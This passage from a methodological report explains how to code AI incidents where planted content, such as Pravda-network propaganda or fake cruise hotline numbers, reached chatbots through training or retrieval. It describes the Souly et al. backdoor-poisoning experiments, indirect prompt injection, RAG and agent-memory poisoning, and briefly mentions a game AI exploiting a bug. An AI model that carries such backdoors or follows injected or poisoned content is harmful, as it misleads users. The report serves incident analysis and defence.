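NewsGuard's *Frequently Asked Questions About Our Methodology* defends the leading and hostile prompts because real people use chatbots in these ways. It also says later tests may find fewer errors because NewsGuard tests claims in the month they are spreading, before fact-checks have appeared and companies have updated their systems. This explanation is plausible for the effigy story, which was only weeks old when four of the ten chatbots repeated it. In an informal retest published by the University of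 Technology Sydney in November 2025, ChatGPT and Copilot both called the story false (UTS, 2025). The explanation is weaker for the March audit as a whole, because its claims went back as far as 2022.

The wording of the questions probably also explains some of the gap. NewsGuard asked why Zelensky had banned Truth Social, and six of the ten chatbots repeated the claim. Alyukov and colleagues asked whether he had banned it, which makes it much easier to answer no.

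The two sides disagree less than their headlines suggest. Sadeghi, who edits NewsGuard's coverage of AI and foreign influence, accepts that chatbots do well on heavily reported events. When NewsGuard asked about the massacre in Bucha, every chatbot except China's DeepSeek identified it as a Russian atrocity. But Sadeghi argues that propagandists exploit gaps in reporting. For example, Russian state media invented a Danish F-16 instructor whom they reported killed in January 2025, and several chatbots repeated the story. In *‘Data Voids’ Cause AI Models to Spread Russian Disinformation*, NewsGuard's co-chief executive, Crovitz, also blames these gaps.

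A data void and grooming can both contribute to the same answer, since a data void is a condition of the web and grooming is something people do. The disagreement is mostly about how much to blame Pravda, which matters more for identifying the causal agent than for establishing how the content reached the model. Both sides rely on links to Pravda pages as evidence, which points largely to retrieval as the route.

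That is a problem for the argument against grooming. Alyukov and colleagues define grooming as getting content into training data, but a model that had absorbed a claim in training could repeat it without linking to anything, and counting links would miss this. The 5% figure is more informative because it includes false answers from either route, but it covers only 13 questions.

### Did the early answers come through retrieval?

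According to DFRLab's archive search, Common Crawl held only 37 pages from Pravda's English-language site in November 2024 and roughly 40,000 a year later. If the chatbots that NewsGuard tested in early 2025 were trained on Common Crawl, that data would have included almost nothing from the site, so retrieval seems a more likely source of their answers than training.

The count alone cannot support that conclusion, because it covers one site in a network of about 150, and the companies' own crawlers may have collected Pravda pages that Common Crawl missed. The same falsehoods also appeared elsewhere. RT's article on biological laboratories was in the archive well before Pravda's English pages were, and a model trained on that article could repeat the claim without having been trained on any Pravda pages.

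The dates are stronger evidence, and they do not depend on whose crawler collected what. NewsGuard published its audit in early March 2025, and some chatbots were citing articles from February. For those articles to be in the weights, a developer would have had to collect them, train a model on them, test it and release it within a few weeks. That short interval and the working links to the articles make retrieval close to certain for those answers.

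Changes over time also fit retrieval, though less conclusively. In NewsGuard's *May 2025 — AI Misinformation Monitor of Leading AI Chatbots* (2025), the chatbots failed to counter Pravda's claims 24% of the time. That figure includes answers that neither repeated nor debunked the claim, so the comparable figure for March is about 52%, not 33%. Changes to search results or filters could cause such a drop within two months more easily than changes to a model's training could, but NewsGuard may also have used easier claims in May.

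beSpacific's *Chatbots Spread Falsehoods 35% of the Time* covers a wider NewsGuard audit of false claims in the news, on all topics. Between August 2024 and August 2025, the share of questions that chatbots declined to answer fell from 31% to zero as they began searching the live web. The share of answers that spread false claims rose from 18% to 35%. Retrieval probably contributed, but the companies also changed their models during that year, and a chatbot that never declines to answer will make more mistakes whatever its sources.

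The early answers about recent claims therefore most likely came from retrieval. For older claims, such as the one about biological laboratories, nobody has ruled out training.

Wikipedia can make the origin of a claim harder to trace. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* found that Wikipedia contributors had been using Pravda sites as sources. A claim repeated on Wikipedia can then reach a model through training data or web search, and the chatbot may cite the Wikipedia article without mentioning Pravda.

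Models trained since November 2025 may have been trained on more Pravda material, because the archive now holds far more of it. DFRLab goes further and concludes that LLM training data "has already been compromised". Its completion tests support this for the RT article and the Chinese press releases. For Pravda, DFRLab concedes that it cannot yet tell, because most of the network's content is newer than the Meta model's training cutoff.

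### Why later audits disagree

Later audits have not settled how often chatbots repeat planted claims. InternetUA's *Дослідження* (2026) describes an audit by the British think tank Demos, which used claims from a sanctioned Russian foundation set up by Yevgeny Prigozhin. NPR and NewsGuard tested chatbots on false claims from Russia, China and Iran that first appeared between December 2025 and July 2026. GDI's researchers deliberately chose topics with little or no mainstream coverage.

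| Audit | Answers tested | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| NewsGuard, March 2025 | 450 from ten chatbots | 34% repeated the false claim |
| Alyukov and colleagues, April 2025 | 416 from four chatbots | 5% supported the false claim |
| Demos, July 2026, in InternetUA | 3,000 from five models | About one in six supported or amplified the claim; 52% rebutted it |
| NPR, July 2026 | 180 from six chatbots | About three-quarters debunked the claim |
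| GDI, October 2026 | 256 from two models | About 70% repeated a contested or false claim |

The choice of questions probably explains much of the spread in the figures. NewsGuard had fact-checked all the claims NPR used, whereas GDI's had received little coverage of any kind. GDI's high figure therefore supports the data void explanation, and GDI also accuses Russia of exploiting the voids in the same study.

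The audits also count different things. GDI's 70% includes answers that attributed the claim to Russian sources or warned that it was unconfirmed. Claude presented the claim as true in 28% of the answers that repeated it, or roughly a fifth of all its answers, and Mistral in 48%, or roughly a third of all its answers. NPR counted an answer as a debunk only if it challenged the claim from the start, analysed it accurately and reached the right conclusion.

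NPR's comparison with ordinary search engines helps in judging the retrieval route. The chatbots let false claims go unchallenged less often than the first page of search results did, so they were not simply repeating whatever the search returned. The AI summaries at the top of search pages let false claims go unchallenged more often than the ordinary results did. Google objected that the questions were rare and that many of the "failed" answers still gave useful context and links.

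Retrieval may also have contributed to the failures, because Claude cited state-aligned sources more often when it failed to debunk a claim than when it succeeded. This is only a correlation, and the subjects on which Claude failed may have had fewer good sources.

Morgan Wack of the University of Zurich and colleagues found that including fact-checking articles in a model's training data may greatly improve its answers. A model that has learned a correction may reject a false page in its search results. A wrong answer may therefore result from a false page in the search results, a missing correction in the training data, or both.

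### What 250 documents did

The 40,000 archived Pravda pages are equivalent to about 0.002% of a single monthly crawl. Some commentators argue that this is enough to affect a model, citing an October 2025 study by the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute. The study tested something much narrower than the claim it is often cited for, that a few hundred web pages can change what a chatbot says.

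In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models of four sizes from scratch, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). They mixed 100, 250 or 500 harmful documents into the training data and trained 72 models in all, with three runs of each configuration. The documents were meant to create a backdoor, a hidden behaviour (here, writing gibberish) that appears only when the user's text contains a particular trigger phrase.

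The backdoor did not work with 100 documents, but with 250 it worked at every model size, even though the largest models had trained on over 20 times more clean data than the smallest. The researchers measured success by how improbable the model's text became after the trigger. An increase of 50 on their scale meant noticeably garbled text, and every model exceeded 200 by the end of training. For the 13-billion-parameter model, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training data. The number of documents therefore mattered more than their share of the total, contrary to what earlier researchers had assumed.

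Souly and colleagues found the same pattern in smaller experiments with other behaviours. In one, a trigger made a model switch from English to German. In another, which altered a later stage of training, a trigger made a chatbot comply with harmful requests it would otherwise have refused. All of these experiments tested backdoors, and none tested whether a model would come to repeat a false claim about the world when asked an ordinary question.

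That difference is likely to matter. A backdoor's trigger phrase is rare, so hardly anything else in the training data competes with it, whereas a false story about Zelensky competes with a great deal of accurate reporting. That story might require many more than 250 documents, while one about an obscure village that no reliable source had written about might require fewer. The study does not show how many documents either story would require.

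Souly and colleagues also did not test whether backdoors from the main training would survive the later training that developers use to make a model helpful and safe. Continued training on clean data slowly weakened the language-switching backdoor. In its account of the work, Anthropic calls the behaviours "low-stakes" and says it is unclear whether the pattern holds for larger models or more harmful behaviours.

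DFRLab nevertheless cites the study as evidence that 250 documents can compromise the answers of "very large" and highly capable models. The largest model in the study had 13 billion parameters, while the one DFRLab tested has 405 billion. The study shows that a small amount of content can affect a model through training, but it does not justify a coder assigning an incident to the training route just because the supplier published more than 250 pages.

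### When to code the route as unknown

A coder should enter "unknown" for the route unless there is evidence about the particular answers in the record that would be surprising if the content had come by the other route or from the user's question. Many schemes have no field for the route, so the coder should record it in the notes, where a second coder can check it.

A coder can normally conclude that the model retrieved a claim if the answer relies on a page that makes the claim and gives a working link to it, if the claim first appeared after the model's training cutoff, or if the claim disappears when someone turns off search. If the question contained the claim, the coder also needs a sign that the chatbot used a source, such as a detail in the answer that was on the page but not in the question.

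The coder needs stronger evidence to attribute a failure to training, because outsiders cannot see the training data. A false claim that keeps appearing in answers to neutral questions with search off would qualify, as would confirmation from the developer. A successful text completion shows that one model had trained on the text, but the coder would still need to connect that text to the false answer. If there is good evidence for each route, the coder should record both.

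Some common kinds of evidence are not enough on their own:

- a page's presence in Common Crawl, or a crawler's visit to the site
- a news report that mentions "training data" without describing a test
- an answer without citations
- the supplier's own account of its aims or success

The last of these is tempting in propaganda cases. John Mark Dougan told a Moscow audience in January 2025 that pushing Russian narratives could "change worldwide AI". This is evidence of his intent, but he had good reason to exaggerate the results, and Alyukov and colleagues note that Kremlin campaigns often do so to justify their budgets.

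Under this rule, the hot dog ranking is a retrieval case because of its date, and ChatGPT's part in the cruise hotline incident is one because of OpenAI's statement about the pages ChatGPT had referenced. That statement does not cover Google's summary, so the coder would need separate evidence for it, such as the links Google displayed beside the summary.

NewsGuard's March 2025 audit is harder to code. The answers that repeated recent claims and linked to Pravda articles are retrieval cases, but most of the answers that repeated a claim had no such link. A coder who can enter only one value for the whole audit should therefore choose "unknown", even though retrieval is the more likely route for the recent claims. The notes should list which tests have been run and which could still be run, so that a later coder can tell an unresolved question from one that nobody investigated.

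## Assigning the lifecycle stage

Most schemes have a single field for the lifecycle stage, with two or three values. A coder could choose the stage at which the fault entered the system, the stage at which the harm appeared, or the last stage at which someone could have prevented it. Two coders who agree on every fact of a case can therefore enter different stages.

### One failure, three dates

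The RT article about alleged American biological weapons laboratories shows the problem well because most of the relevant dates are known. RT published it in January 2023. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B learned the article's content in training, and Meta released the model in July 2024 with weights that anyone could download.

Nobody has recorded a victim, so the rest of the example is hypothetical. Suppose a company built a chatbot on this model, and in March 2025 the chatbot told a local newspaper that the laboratories were real, and the newspaper printed it.

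The fault entered the system before deployment, when Meta trained the model, and the harm appeared after deployment, in March 2025. The last chance to prevent the harm depends on which company the coder considers. Meta could have removed the article from its data before training, but it could not change copies of the model that other people had already downloaded. The company that built the chatbot could have added a check or chosen another model at any point until the chatbot answered.

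In the cruise hotline case, by contrast, all three dates fall after deployment. The scammers posted their number when Google's and OpenAI's products were already in use, and both companies could have blocked it at any time before the answers appeared.

| | Laboratories claim (partly hypothetical) | Cruise hotline |
|---|---|---|
| Fault entered the system | Before July 2024: pre-deployment | After launch: post-deployment |
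| Harm appeared | March 2025: post-deployment | August 2025: post-deployment |
| Model developer's last chance to prevent it | Before July 2024: pre-deployment | August 2025: post-deployment |

If a coder assigns the stage by when the harm occurred, both cases get the same code, although one company would need to clean its training data and the other its search results. Using either the time the fault arose or the developer's last chance to prevent the harm separates them, but the second method requires the coder to specify whose chance counts. Someone, if only the victim, could nearly always have intervened just before the harm, so without that detail the code would almost always be "post-deployment".

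### What the MIT timing field records

Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2024), in *The AI Risk Repository*, designed the MIT timing field to sort risks that they had collected from 65 documents. The AI Incident Database uses the same definition. The field records "the stage in the AI lifecycle at which the risk is presented as occurring", and it has three values:

- **Pre-deployment** is for risks that date from the time before developers have finished the system and people have started using it. One example is a weakness caused by a coding error.
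- **Post-deployment** is for risks that arise once the system has been deployed, such as misuse.
- **Other** is for risks without a clearly defined time, including those that may occur both before and after deployment.

Slattery and colleagues adapted the field from a 2016 taxonomy by the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who had not defined deployment. They took deployment to mean that end users, not just developers, are using the product, so a test by the company's own staff is pre-deployment and a public trial version is post-deployment.

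The adaptation also changed which event the field dates. Yampolskiy sorted AI systems by when they became dangerous, which is close to asking when the fault arose. MIT's version depends on when a source presents the risk as occurring, and a source can present either the fault or the harm. For example, one model could easily be trained on toxic content and also show toxic content to people. Slattery and colleagues give the example of a repository user separating sources about the training, which is pre-deployment, from sources about the output, which is post-deployment.

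They had good reason to use the word "presented", because they were cataloguing what other writers had said about risk and wanted to record it without adding their own interpretation. But a coder reading an incident report wants to know about the event, and the text is only evidence of it. A coder who follows the text's emphasis is partly coding the journalist's choice of angle.

This also helps explain why nearly every reported incident is coded post-deployment. An event counts as an incident only if it causes harm or nearly does, and a false answer normally harms nobody until someone outside the company reads it. Journalists hear about these failures from users or find them by testing public products, and they rarely see the training. People who write about risks in general can more easily describe a danger in a dataset before it has hurt anyone. In MIT's collection of risks, 13% were pre-deployment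 and 25% were "Other", compared with about 3% of the coded incidents for the two values together.

A few incidents belong before deployment because developing the system was itself harmful. If a company collects people's private photographs to train a model, the harm may be complete before the model has any users. Planted content seldom causes harm before deployment, so a post-deployment code on an incident involving it mostly reflects what counts as an incident and is poor evidence that the fault arose after release.

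"Other" is the right value when the source gives no usable indication of time, or when it presents the risk as occurring at both stages. Slattery and colleagues allow only one value per field and put cases of the second kind under "Other". Incident 968, on the Pravda network, is a plausible candidate because it includes explanations based on both training and retrieval. The classifier chose post-deployment, which is defensible if the chatbots' answers are the main subject, but a coder who gave both explanations equal weight should choose "Other".

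A report about false answers from a public chatbot presents the risk as occurring after deployment, whether the false claims reached the answers through the model's weights or through a search. The coder should therefore choose "Post-deployment" rather than "Other" even when the route is unknown, as it is for many answers in NewsGuard's 2024 audit. "Other" can mean either "both" or "unclear", so a coder who chooses it should write down which one applies.

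### Development, use or malfunction

The OECD definition quoted by Sidhu and colleagues covers injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of rights, and harm to property, communities or the environment. An event that causes any of these is an AI incident if the harm results, even indirectly, from an AI system's "development, use or malfunction". Development, use and malfunction can look at first like another set of lifecycle stages.

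The wording is used to decide whether an event counts as an incident. It does not require anyone to choose among "development", "use" and "malfunction", and the three terms would work poorly as codes. Development and use are roughly periods in a system's life, but a malfunction is a kind of failure that can occur in either period, and planted content can cause harm without a malfunction. The RT example could involve both development, when Meta trained the model, and use, when the newspaper relied on it.

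A coder therefore cannot treat "development" as pre-deployment and the other two terms as post-deployment. The EU AI Act's definition of a serious incident is even less useful for assigning a stage, because it begins with "an incident or malfunctioning of an AI system" and then lists the harms without mentioning development or use.

### How the security schemes divide the same ground

Security researchers have more precise categories because they need to know where an attacker got in. One such scheme appears in *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the March 2025 edition of publication AI 100-2 from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The scheme classifies attacks along five dimensions: the stage at which the attacker mounts the attack, the type of AI system, and the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge.

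For generative AI, the main division is between training and deployment. Data poisoning is a training-time attack in which the attacker controls some of the material a model learns from. Indirect prompt injection happens at inference time, when a trained model is producing answers. The attacker hides instructions in a web page or document that the model will read. This can work because a language model receives its instructions and the content it reads through the same channel. The attacker is a third party, and the user is often the victim.

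Vassilev and colleagues also separate the start of an attack from its effects, at least in one passage. They write that attacks disrupting a predictive system (one that classifies or forecasts) can begin in training or deployment, but that people typically feel the impact in deployment. NIST's stage is when the attack begins, and MIT's is usually when people feel its impact. If someone had planted the article in the RT example to influence models, NIST would code it as a training-time attack and MIT would code it as post-deployment, and both codes would be correct.

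*ATLAS* (2026) is a catalogue of attacks on AI systems from MITRE, an American nonprofit research organisation. Its July 2026 release groups techniques by the attacker's goal, such as gaining access or avoiding detection. It has no lifecycle field, so users have to infer the stage from the technique. For example, Training Data Poisoning covers tampering with the data used to train or fine-tune a model. According to its entry, the effect may persist after the poisoned data is no longer accessible.

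ATLAS has a separate entry for poisoned retrieval sources, which MITRE D3FEND reproduces as *RAG Poisoning*. RAG stands for retrieval-augmented generation, a technical name for answering from retrieved content. The attacker puts content where a RAG system will index it, so that it turns up in later searches. Prompt injection is a separate technique that an attacker can combine with RAG poisoning.

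The third scheme comes from the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a nonprofit that publishes a list of ten major risks for applications built on language models. The 2025 edition, which MITRE cites in ATLAS, has separate entries for prompt injection, data and model poisoning, vector and embedding weaknesses, and misinformation. Embeddings are the numerical form in which many retrieval systems store documents. OWASP's poisoning entry covers tampering with both training data and embedding data, so a coder cannot determine the lifecycle stage from the entry's name.

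### False content with no hidden instruction

Most of the planted content in this literature contains no instructions. For example, the cruise scammers posted a phone number, and Pravda publishes articles. A system that treats such a page as accurate has relied on a bad source rather than followed a hidden instruction.

The clearest place for this in ATLAS is the RAG Poisoning entry, which states that the attacker's content "may include false or misleading information" and lists prompt injections as a further possibility. MITRE D3FEND's *Retrieval Content Crafting*, on the related technique of writing material for a system to retrieve, likewise says that the content can stand alone or accompany an injection. The attacker has to get the content into "the victim's database". The scammers did this by posting their number where crawlers would find it and add it to a search index, which is also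 a database, although some of the wording suits a company's private document store better than the open web.

NIST's scheme fits less well. It has a category for poisoning the knowledge base of a retrieval system, but lists it as a technique of indirect prompt injection. A coder who stops at the broader heading would record the cruise number as an injection, although it contained no instructions for the model.

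The label matters because the defences differ. Vassilev and colleagues list measures against indirect prompt injection, such as filtering instructions out of outside material and training models to give less authority to untrusted text. A filter for instructions would not flag a forum post giving a cruise line's supposed phone number. Google would have needed to check the number against the business information it already held.

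The NIST and ATLAS schemes also apply only when there is an attacker. Vassilev and colleagues explicitly exclude flaws, such as inaccuracy, that cause failures without adversarial use, and the ATLAS entries describe what "adversaries" may do. The April Fool's story about microscopic bees, which Google's AI Overviews cited as fact, therefore fits neither scheme unless someone published it to deceive the system. The MIT timing field applies with or without an attacker, so a joke, a mistake and a lie that reached users in the same way should get the same stage.

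| What happened | NIST | ATLAS | OWASP, 2025 | MIT timing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An attacker's content entered the training data | Data poisoning, at training time | Training Data Poisoning | Data and model poisoning | Usually post-deployment if the report is about answers; pre-deployment if it is only about training |
| The model read a page with hidden instructions | Indirect prompt injection, at inference time | LLM Prompt Injection | Prompt injection | Post-deployment |
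| The model retrieved an attacker's false page with no instructions | Knowledge base poisoning, under indirect prompt injection | RAG Poisoning | No exact match; poisoning, embedding weaknesses or misinformation | Post-deployment |
| The model retrieved a joke or an honest mistake | Out of scope | Out of scope | Misinformation is closest | Post-deployment |

### Search, retraining and memory

All these schemes work best for a system that a developer trains once, releases and leaves alone. Few current products are like that.

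Failures involving live search are the easiest to assign a stage. The model retrieves the page seconds before it answers, so the fault and the harm occur almost together, after deployment. However, someone decided before launch to let forum posts supply phone numbers. MIT's example of a pre-deployment risk is a vulnerability from a coding error, and a person classifying the failure might reasonably treat this design choice the same way. The Washington Post's article criticizes Google's design, but it presents the scam as something that happens to people who use the product. Post-deployment is the better code unless the source is mainly about the design decision.

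The stage is harder to assign when a model is repeatedly retrained, because MIT's two definitions of deployment do not quite match. The longer definition refers to a product in the hands of end users. MIT AI Risk Initiative's *What are the risks of Artificial Intelligence?* has a shorter one, which refers to the time after "the AI model has been trained and deployed". ChatGPT has had users since November 2022, but OpenAI has replaced the model behind it many times. If a false article from 2025 entered the training data of a model released in 2026, the fault arose before that model was deployed but more than two years after the product was.

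Taken literally, the product reading would make every later round of training post-deployment, and the field would be even less informative than it is now. Coders should therefore count from the release of the version that gave the answer. The same rule applies to manipulated user feedback, which ATLAS includes under Training Data Poisoning. A company may collect feedback from a live product to train its next model, and manipulation of that feedback is a pre-deployment fault for the next version.

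The same rule helps when several organisations build one product. Vassilev and colleagues point out that the data, the model and the application often come from different organisations. Suppose a travel company takes a model that Meta released a year ago, trains it further on hotel reviews, some of them fake, and then launches a booking assistant. The fake reviews entered the training data after Meta's release but before the assistant launched, so for an incident involving the assistant, the fault is pre-deployment.

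Stored memory is a separate case. Some AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with tools such as a browser or an email account, keep notes that they consult later. The security company Zenity worked with MITRE to add 14 techniques and subtechniques to MITRE's ATLAS catalogue, including one for manipulating the context an agent's model relies on. A related entry covers malicious instructions in a chat thread, which may continue over several sessions. In a shared workplace channel, one person's message can affect what the agent later tells everyone else.

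Plain falsehoods can enter in a similar way. MITRE D3FEND's *AI Agent Tool Data Poisoning* covers false or misleading information that an agent picks up through its tools, and an agent that saves such a claim to memory might repeat it months later. Nobody has retrained the model, so the fault and the harm are both post-deployment, but deleting the original page would no longer fix the problem. In that respect, memory is more like training than search. The stage code doesn't capture this persistence, so the coder should record both the date the system took in the content and the date of the answer.

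### Is a coarse field good enough?

There is a reasonable case for keeping just two main values. News reports seldom contain enough evidence to separate pretraining from fine-tuning, or an index from a memory, so a form with eight stages would encourage coders to guess. A coarse field also works as well for a self-driving car or a hiring tool as for a chatbot. A division into before and after people used the system should still make sense in ten years. By contrast, Sidhu and colleagues point out that a scheme organised by technology and written before the transformer, the design behind today's language models, would now put most incidents under "other". Revising such categories every few years would keep them relevant but make older records hard to compare with newer ones.

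One objection to this coding is that the field now does little to distinguish incidents. Someone who entered "post-deployment" for every incident without reading any would match about 97% of the published values. The code also groups failures that need quite different remedies, such as a false claim in the weights and a false page in a search index. A regulator could also easily misread "post-deployment" to mean that nothing before release could have prevented the harm, which does not follow if the coder was recording when the harm occurred.

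Sidhu and colleagues ask whether categories designed for risks can be adapted to incidents. The lifecycle stage field probably can be, provided that nobody expects it to record three different things. Replacing it with a finer-grained field would break the comparison with existing records and would not remove the ambiguity, since "fine-tuning" can also describe when the fault arose but not when the harm occurred. A coder could instead keep the MIT value as it is and add two short entries, one for when the fault entered and one for the last chance to prevent it. This would take a few minutes, and the coder could enter "unknown" where evidence is missing without affecting the main code.

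### A procedure for coders

The steps below assume that the coder has already fixed the event and recorded the evidence about the route.

1. **Identify the version.** Write down which product gave the answer, which version of it if anyone knows, and when end users could first use that version. Count deployment from that date. Tests by the developer's own staff come before it, and public trials come after it.

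2. **Check what the scheme dates.** For MIT's field, it is when the source presents the risk as occurring. For NIST's, it is when the attacker mounted the attack. Never copy a value from one to the other.

3. **Choose the MIT value.** If the source is about what the system told or did to people outside the company, enter "post-deployment", even if the route is unknown. The cruise hotline and NewsGuard's audits both belong here. If the source is only about something that happened before release, enter "pre-deployment". DFRLab's finding that a base model had absorbed the RT article would be an example, if a database accepted it without a victim. If the source presents the risk as occurring at both stages, or gives no usable time, enter "Other" and note which.

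4. **Date the fault separately.** Record when the false content entered this version, and whether it did so through training, retrieval or stored memory. The date on which someone published the content is not enough, because a page may sit on the web for years before any system takes it in. Enter "unknown" if the evidence does not settle the matter.

5. **Date the last chance to prevent the harm, and name whose chance it was.** For a model that anyone can download, the developer's last chance may have been before release, while the deployer's came later. Leave out what the victim might have done.

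6. **Add a security category only if it fits.** Use NIST or ATLAS if there is evidence of an attacker. Reserve "prompt injection" for content that contained instructions to the model, and record a plain falsehood in a retrieved page as a poisoned source. If the supplier was joking or mistaken, leave the security field empty and keep the stage from step 3.

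## Assigning the causal agent

A coder who has settled the event, the route and the stage may still have six candidates for the causal agent: the content supplier, the archive or search index, the developer, the deployer, the user and the AI system itself. More evidence often doesn't help the coder choose among them. In the cruise hotline case, nobody disputes that scammers posted the number, that Google's and OpenAI's products repeated it, or that Alex Rivlin called it, but people disagree about which of these to call the main cause.

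### Six candidates

The content supplier is the natural choice of causal agent when there is evidence that they published something false in order to deceive. The page alone may not reveal that purpose. A satirist also supplies false content, but whoever wrote the April Fool's story about microscopic bees presumably expected readers to get the joke, so it would be harsh to name that writer as the cause of an AI system's error.

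Archives and search indexes pass on so much material that naming one as the causal agent rarely explains a failure. Common Crawl archived the RT article about biological laboratories just as it archived billions of other pages. The operator of an archive or index is a better candidate if it did something unusual, such as continuing to serve a page after someone reported it as a fraud. When the developer owns the index, as Google does, the coder should treat decisions about the index as the developer's.

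Developers choose the training data and influence how much a model relies on the pages it retrieves. Deployers choose what people will use the system for. If one company does both, the coder should note which decision is at issue. Google acted as a developer when it built a system that could not distinguish real hotlines from fake ones, and as a deployer when it showed that system's summaries to people searching for phone numbers.

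The user is usually the victim and therefore a poor choice of causal agent. The exceptions are mainly people whose job includes checking claims. If a newspaper printed a chatbot's claim about secret laboratories without checking it, it would be reasonable to name the editors as the cause of their readers' false belief.

Naming the AI system as the causal agent makes most sense when the system itself added the falsehood, as Meta's chatbot did when it said without evidence that a fake Facebook number was genuine. When a system accurately repeats a false page, naming the system identifies where the error appeared but not its source.

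### The MIT entity and intent fields

Two fields in MIT's Causal Taxonomy concern the agent. Entity is the party that a source presents as the main cause. Intent is whether the source presents the risk as an "expected or unexpected outcome from pursuing a goal". The AI Incident Database's page on the scheme defines the values and counts the incidents with each:

| Field | Value | Definition | Incidents, July 2026 |
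|---|---|---|---|
| Entity | AI | The risk comes from decisions or actions of the AI system itself, such as generating harmful content | 699 |
| Entity | Human | The risk comes from human actions, such as choosing poor training data, malicious design or improper use | 281 |
| Entity | Other | The main cause is neither a human nor an AI system, or is ambiguous | 8 |
| Intent | Intentional | The risk is an expected outcome of pursuing a specific goal | 416 |
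| Intent | Unintentional | The risk is an unintended consequence | 560 |
| Intent | Other | The source does not make the intent clear, or the risk may occur both ways | 12 |

The category "Human" applies equally to a scammer, a Google engineer, a forum moderator and a careless user. Even after choosing among the six candidates, a coder can often record only that the cause was a person rather than the AI system.

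The intent field contains a trap, because the definition mentions a goal without specifying whose. Take the rabies story that DuckDuckGo's AI search picked up from Reddit. A coder could treat at least three acts as the main cause:

| Act | Entity | Intent |
|---|---|---|
| Reddit users posted an invented story | Human | Intentional |
| DuckDuckGo let its AI search rely on such posts | Human | Unintentional |
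| The AI system presented the story as fact | AI | Unintentional |

Each row is a defensible coding, but it is a mistake to combine the entity from one row with the intent from another. A coder who enters "AI" because the system gave the false answer, and "Intentional" because the Reddit users made the story up, has wrongly described the AI system as deceiving people on purpose.

The published totals suggest that the combination of "AI" and "Intentional" is common. If the same 988 incidents have values for both fields, at least 127 must have this combination, because at most 289 of the 416 intentional incidents can be coded "Human" or "Other".

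Some of the 127 are probably correct. One of MIT's examples of an intentional risk is an AI system that someone has programmed to deceive. The system may be the entity there, even though the goal is its maker's. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (2021) mentions a video game's AI that exploited a bug to overpower human players, in line with its goal. But others may mix two acts, and nobody can separate the two groups using the codes alone.

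The coder can avoid this mistake by writing a sentence with one subject and one verb, such as "Reddit users invented a death", and taking both the causal agent and the lifecycle stage from it. The sentence that defines the event may describe several people's acts, so it is not enough.

Labelling a cause only as intentional or unintentional also doesn't show whether anyone was negligent. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* describes an older scheme with four values for agency: accidental, negligent, innocuous and malicious. Under that scheme, a company that ignored warnings about fake hotlines could be classed as negligent, and the writer of the bee story as innocuous. Both would probably be classed as unintentional in MIT's scheme.

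The same paper found some degree of malicious intent in only 8 of the 92 incidents then in the AI Incident Database, whereas MIT classifies 42% of incidents as "Intentional". The spread of tools for making fakes probably explains part of the difference, but the two figures also measure different things, since an intentional act need not be malicious.

### The AI Incident Database's role fields

Editors at the AI Incident Database do not have to choose a main cause. They fill in four fields, each of which can hold several names:

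- **Alleged developer:** whoever created, trained, supplied or materially built the AI technology.
- **Alleged deployer:** whoever selected, operated, implemented, authorised or intentionally used the system in the real-world setting.
- **Alleged harmed or nearly harmed parties:** the people, groups or institutions that suffered the harm, or an interest such as privacy.
- **Implicated systems:** the products, models, platforms and workflows involved.

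Atherton and McGregor tell editors to give both a specific name and a general class where they can, and only a general class, such as "scammers", when they do not know the name. Editors should not guess the developer from an output's style or from which products are most popular.

Planted content fits the deployer field badly. The October 2026 guide lists attackers and campaign operators as typical deployers, alongside employers, platforms and ordinary users. This works for a scammer who clones someone's voice or a propagandist who uses a chatbot to write fake articles, because both do operate an AI system. The guide's advice on influence campaigns is likewise written for campaigns that use AI to create, translate, target or distribute their material.

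The record of the cruise scam lists the scammers as deployers, although they only had to post text on websites. Pravda's operators have the same role in the record of their case, so a reader who took the field literally would conclude that a propaganda network had put ChatGPT into service.

The guide has no role field specifically for content suppliers, but it does have a rule for the sites that carry their material. A social media platform is listed under implicated systems if it carried a campaign, and under deployer only if its owner operated the AI system. A forum that hosted a fake number would therefore probably be an implicated system, like the chatbot that repeated the number. A satirist fits none of the four fields, because a person who never meant an AI system to read the joke has not intentionally used one. An editor would probably have to mention the satirist in the description.

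Atherton and McGregor give no explicit reason for counting attackers as deployers, but the choice is understandable. Their definition includes anyone who intentionally uses a system, and scammers who post a number for chatbots to find are arguably using the chatbots to reach victims. The database also has to cover car crashes, deepfakes and faulty court filings with the same four fields. These fields draw on one shared list of names, and the field a name appears in shows its role. A fifth field for attackers would be blank in most records, and editors would have to reread old reports to fill it in.

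The design also lets editors record who took part without deciding who was most to blame. The guide warns that a company's number of incidents does not measure its culpability.

These are good reasons for a database that people mainly search, but they make it a poor source for counting causes. The deployer field doesn't show how often outsiders manipulated an AI system without operating it. To count those cases, an analyst would have to find the records tagged "scammers" or "information manipulation actors" and read the reports. Editors could make this easier by explaining the outsiders' role in the editor's note, which the guide allows for an "unusual entity placement".

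### Technical causes

The Goals, Methods, and Failures scheme focuses on what went wrong in the technology and leaves people out. Pittaras and McGregor describe the process in *A Taxonomic System for Failure Cause Analysis of Open Source AI Incidents*. A coder first identifies the system's goal, which is nearly always clear from news reports. The coder then uses earlier incidents with the same goal, along with expert knowledge, to work out the likely technology and technical causes.

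In one example, Israeli police arrested a Palestinian man after Facebook translated his "good morning" as "attack them". The system's goal was translation. Earlier translation incidents and the reports on this one suggest that its method was a neural network and that the failure was caused by limited training data and a bias in that data. The scheme has no label for the police who made the arrest.

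Coders mark a label "known" if they are nearly certain and "potential" if they are less sure but still think it likely. They also link each label to the passage in the report that supports it. In the first 41 incidents, they assigned an average of 3.78 technical causes per incident, and 51% of all labels were "potential".

This marking suits planted content because much about the route is uncertain. In the cruise case, for example, a coder could mark reliance on unreliable web pages as known for ChatGPT and potential for Google's summary. MIT's fields have no equivalent, so guesses and certainties are recorded the same way. Using earlier incidents carries a risk, however, because if the first coder to see a fake hotline case labels it a hallucination, later coders may copy the label to cases where the system accurately repeated a page.

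### Attacks, misuse and failures

Hoffmann (2025), in *The Mechanisms of AI Harm*, classifies incidents by how the harm came about. The report, published by CSET, has three intentional mechanisms and three unintentional ones:

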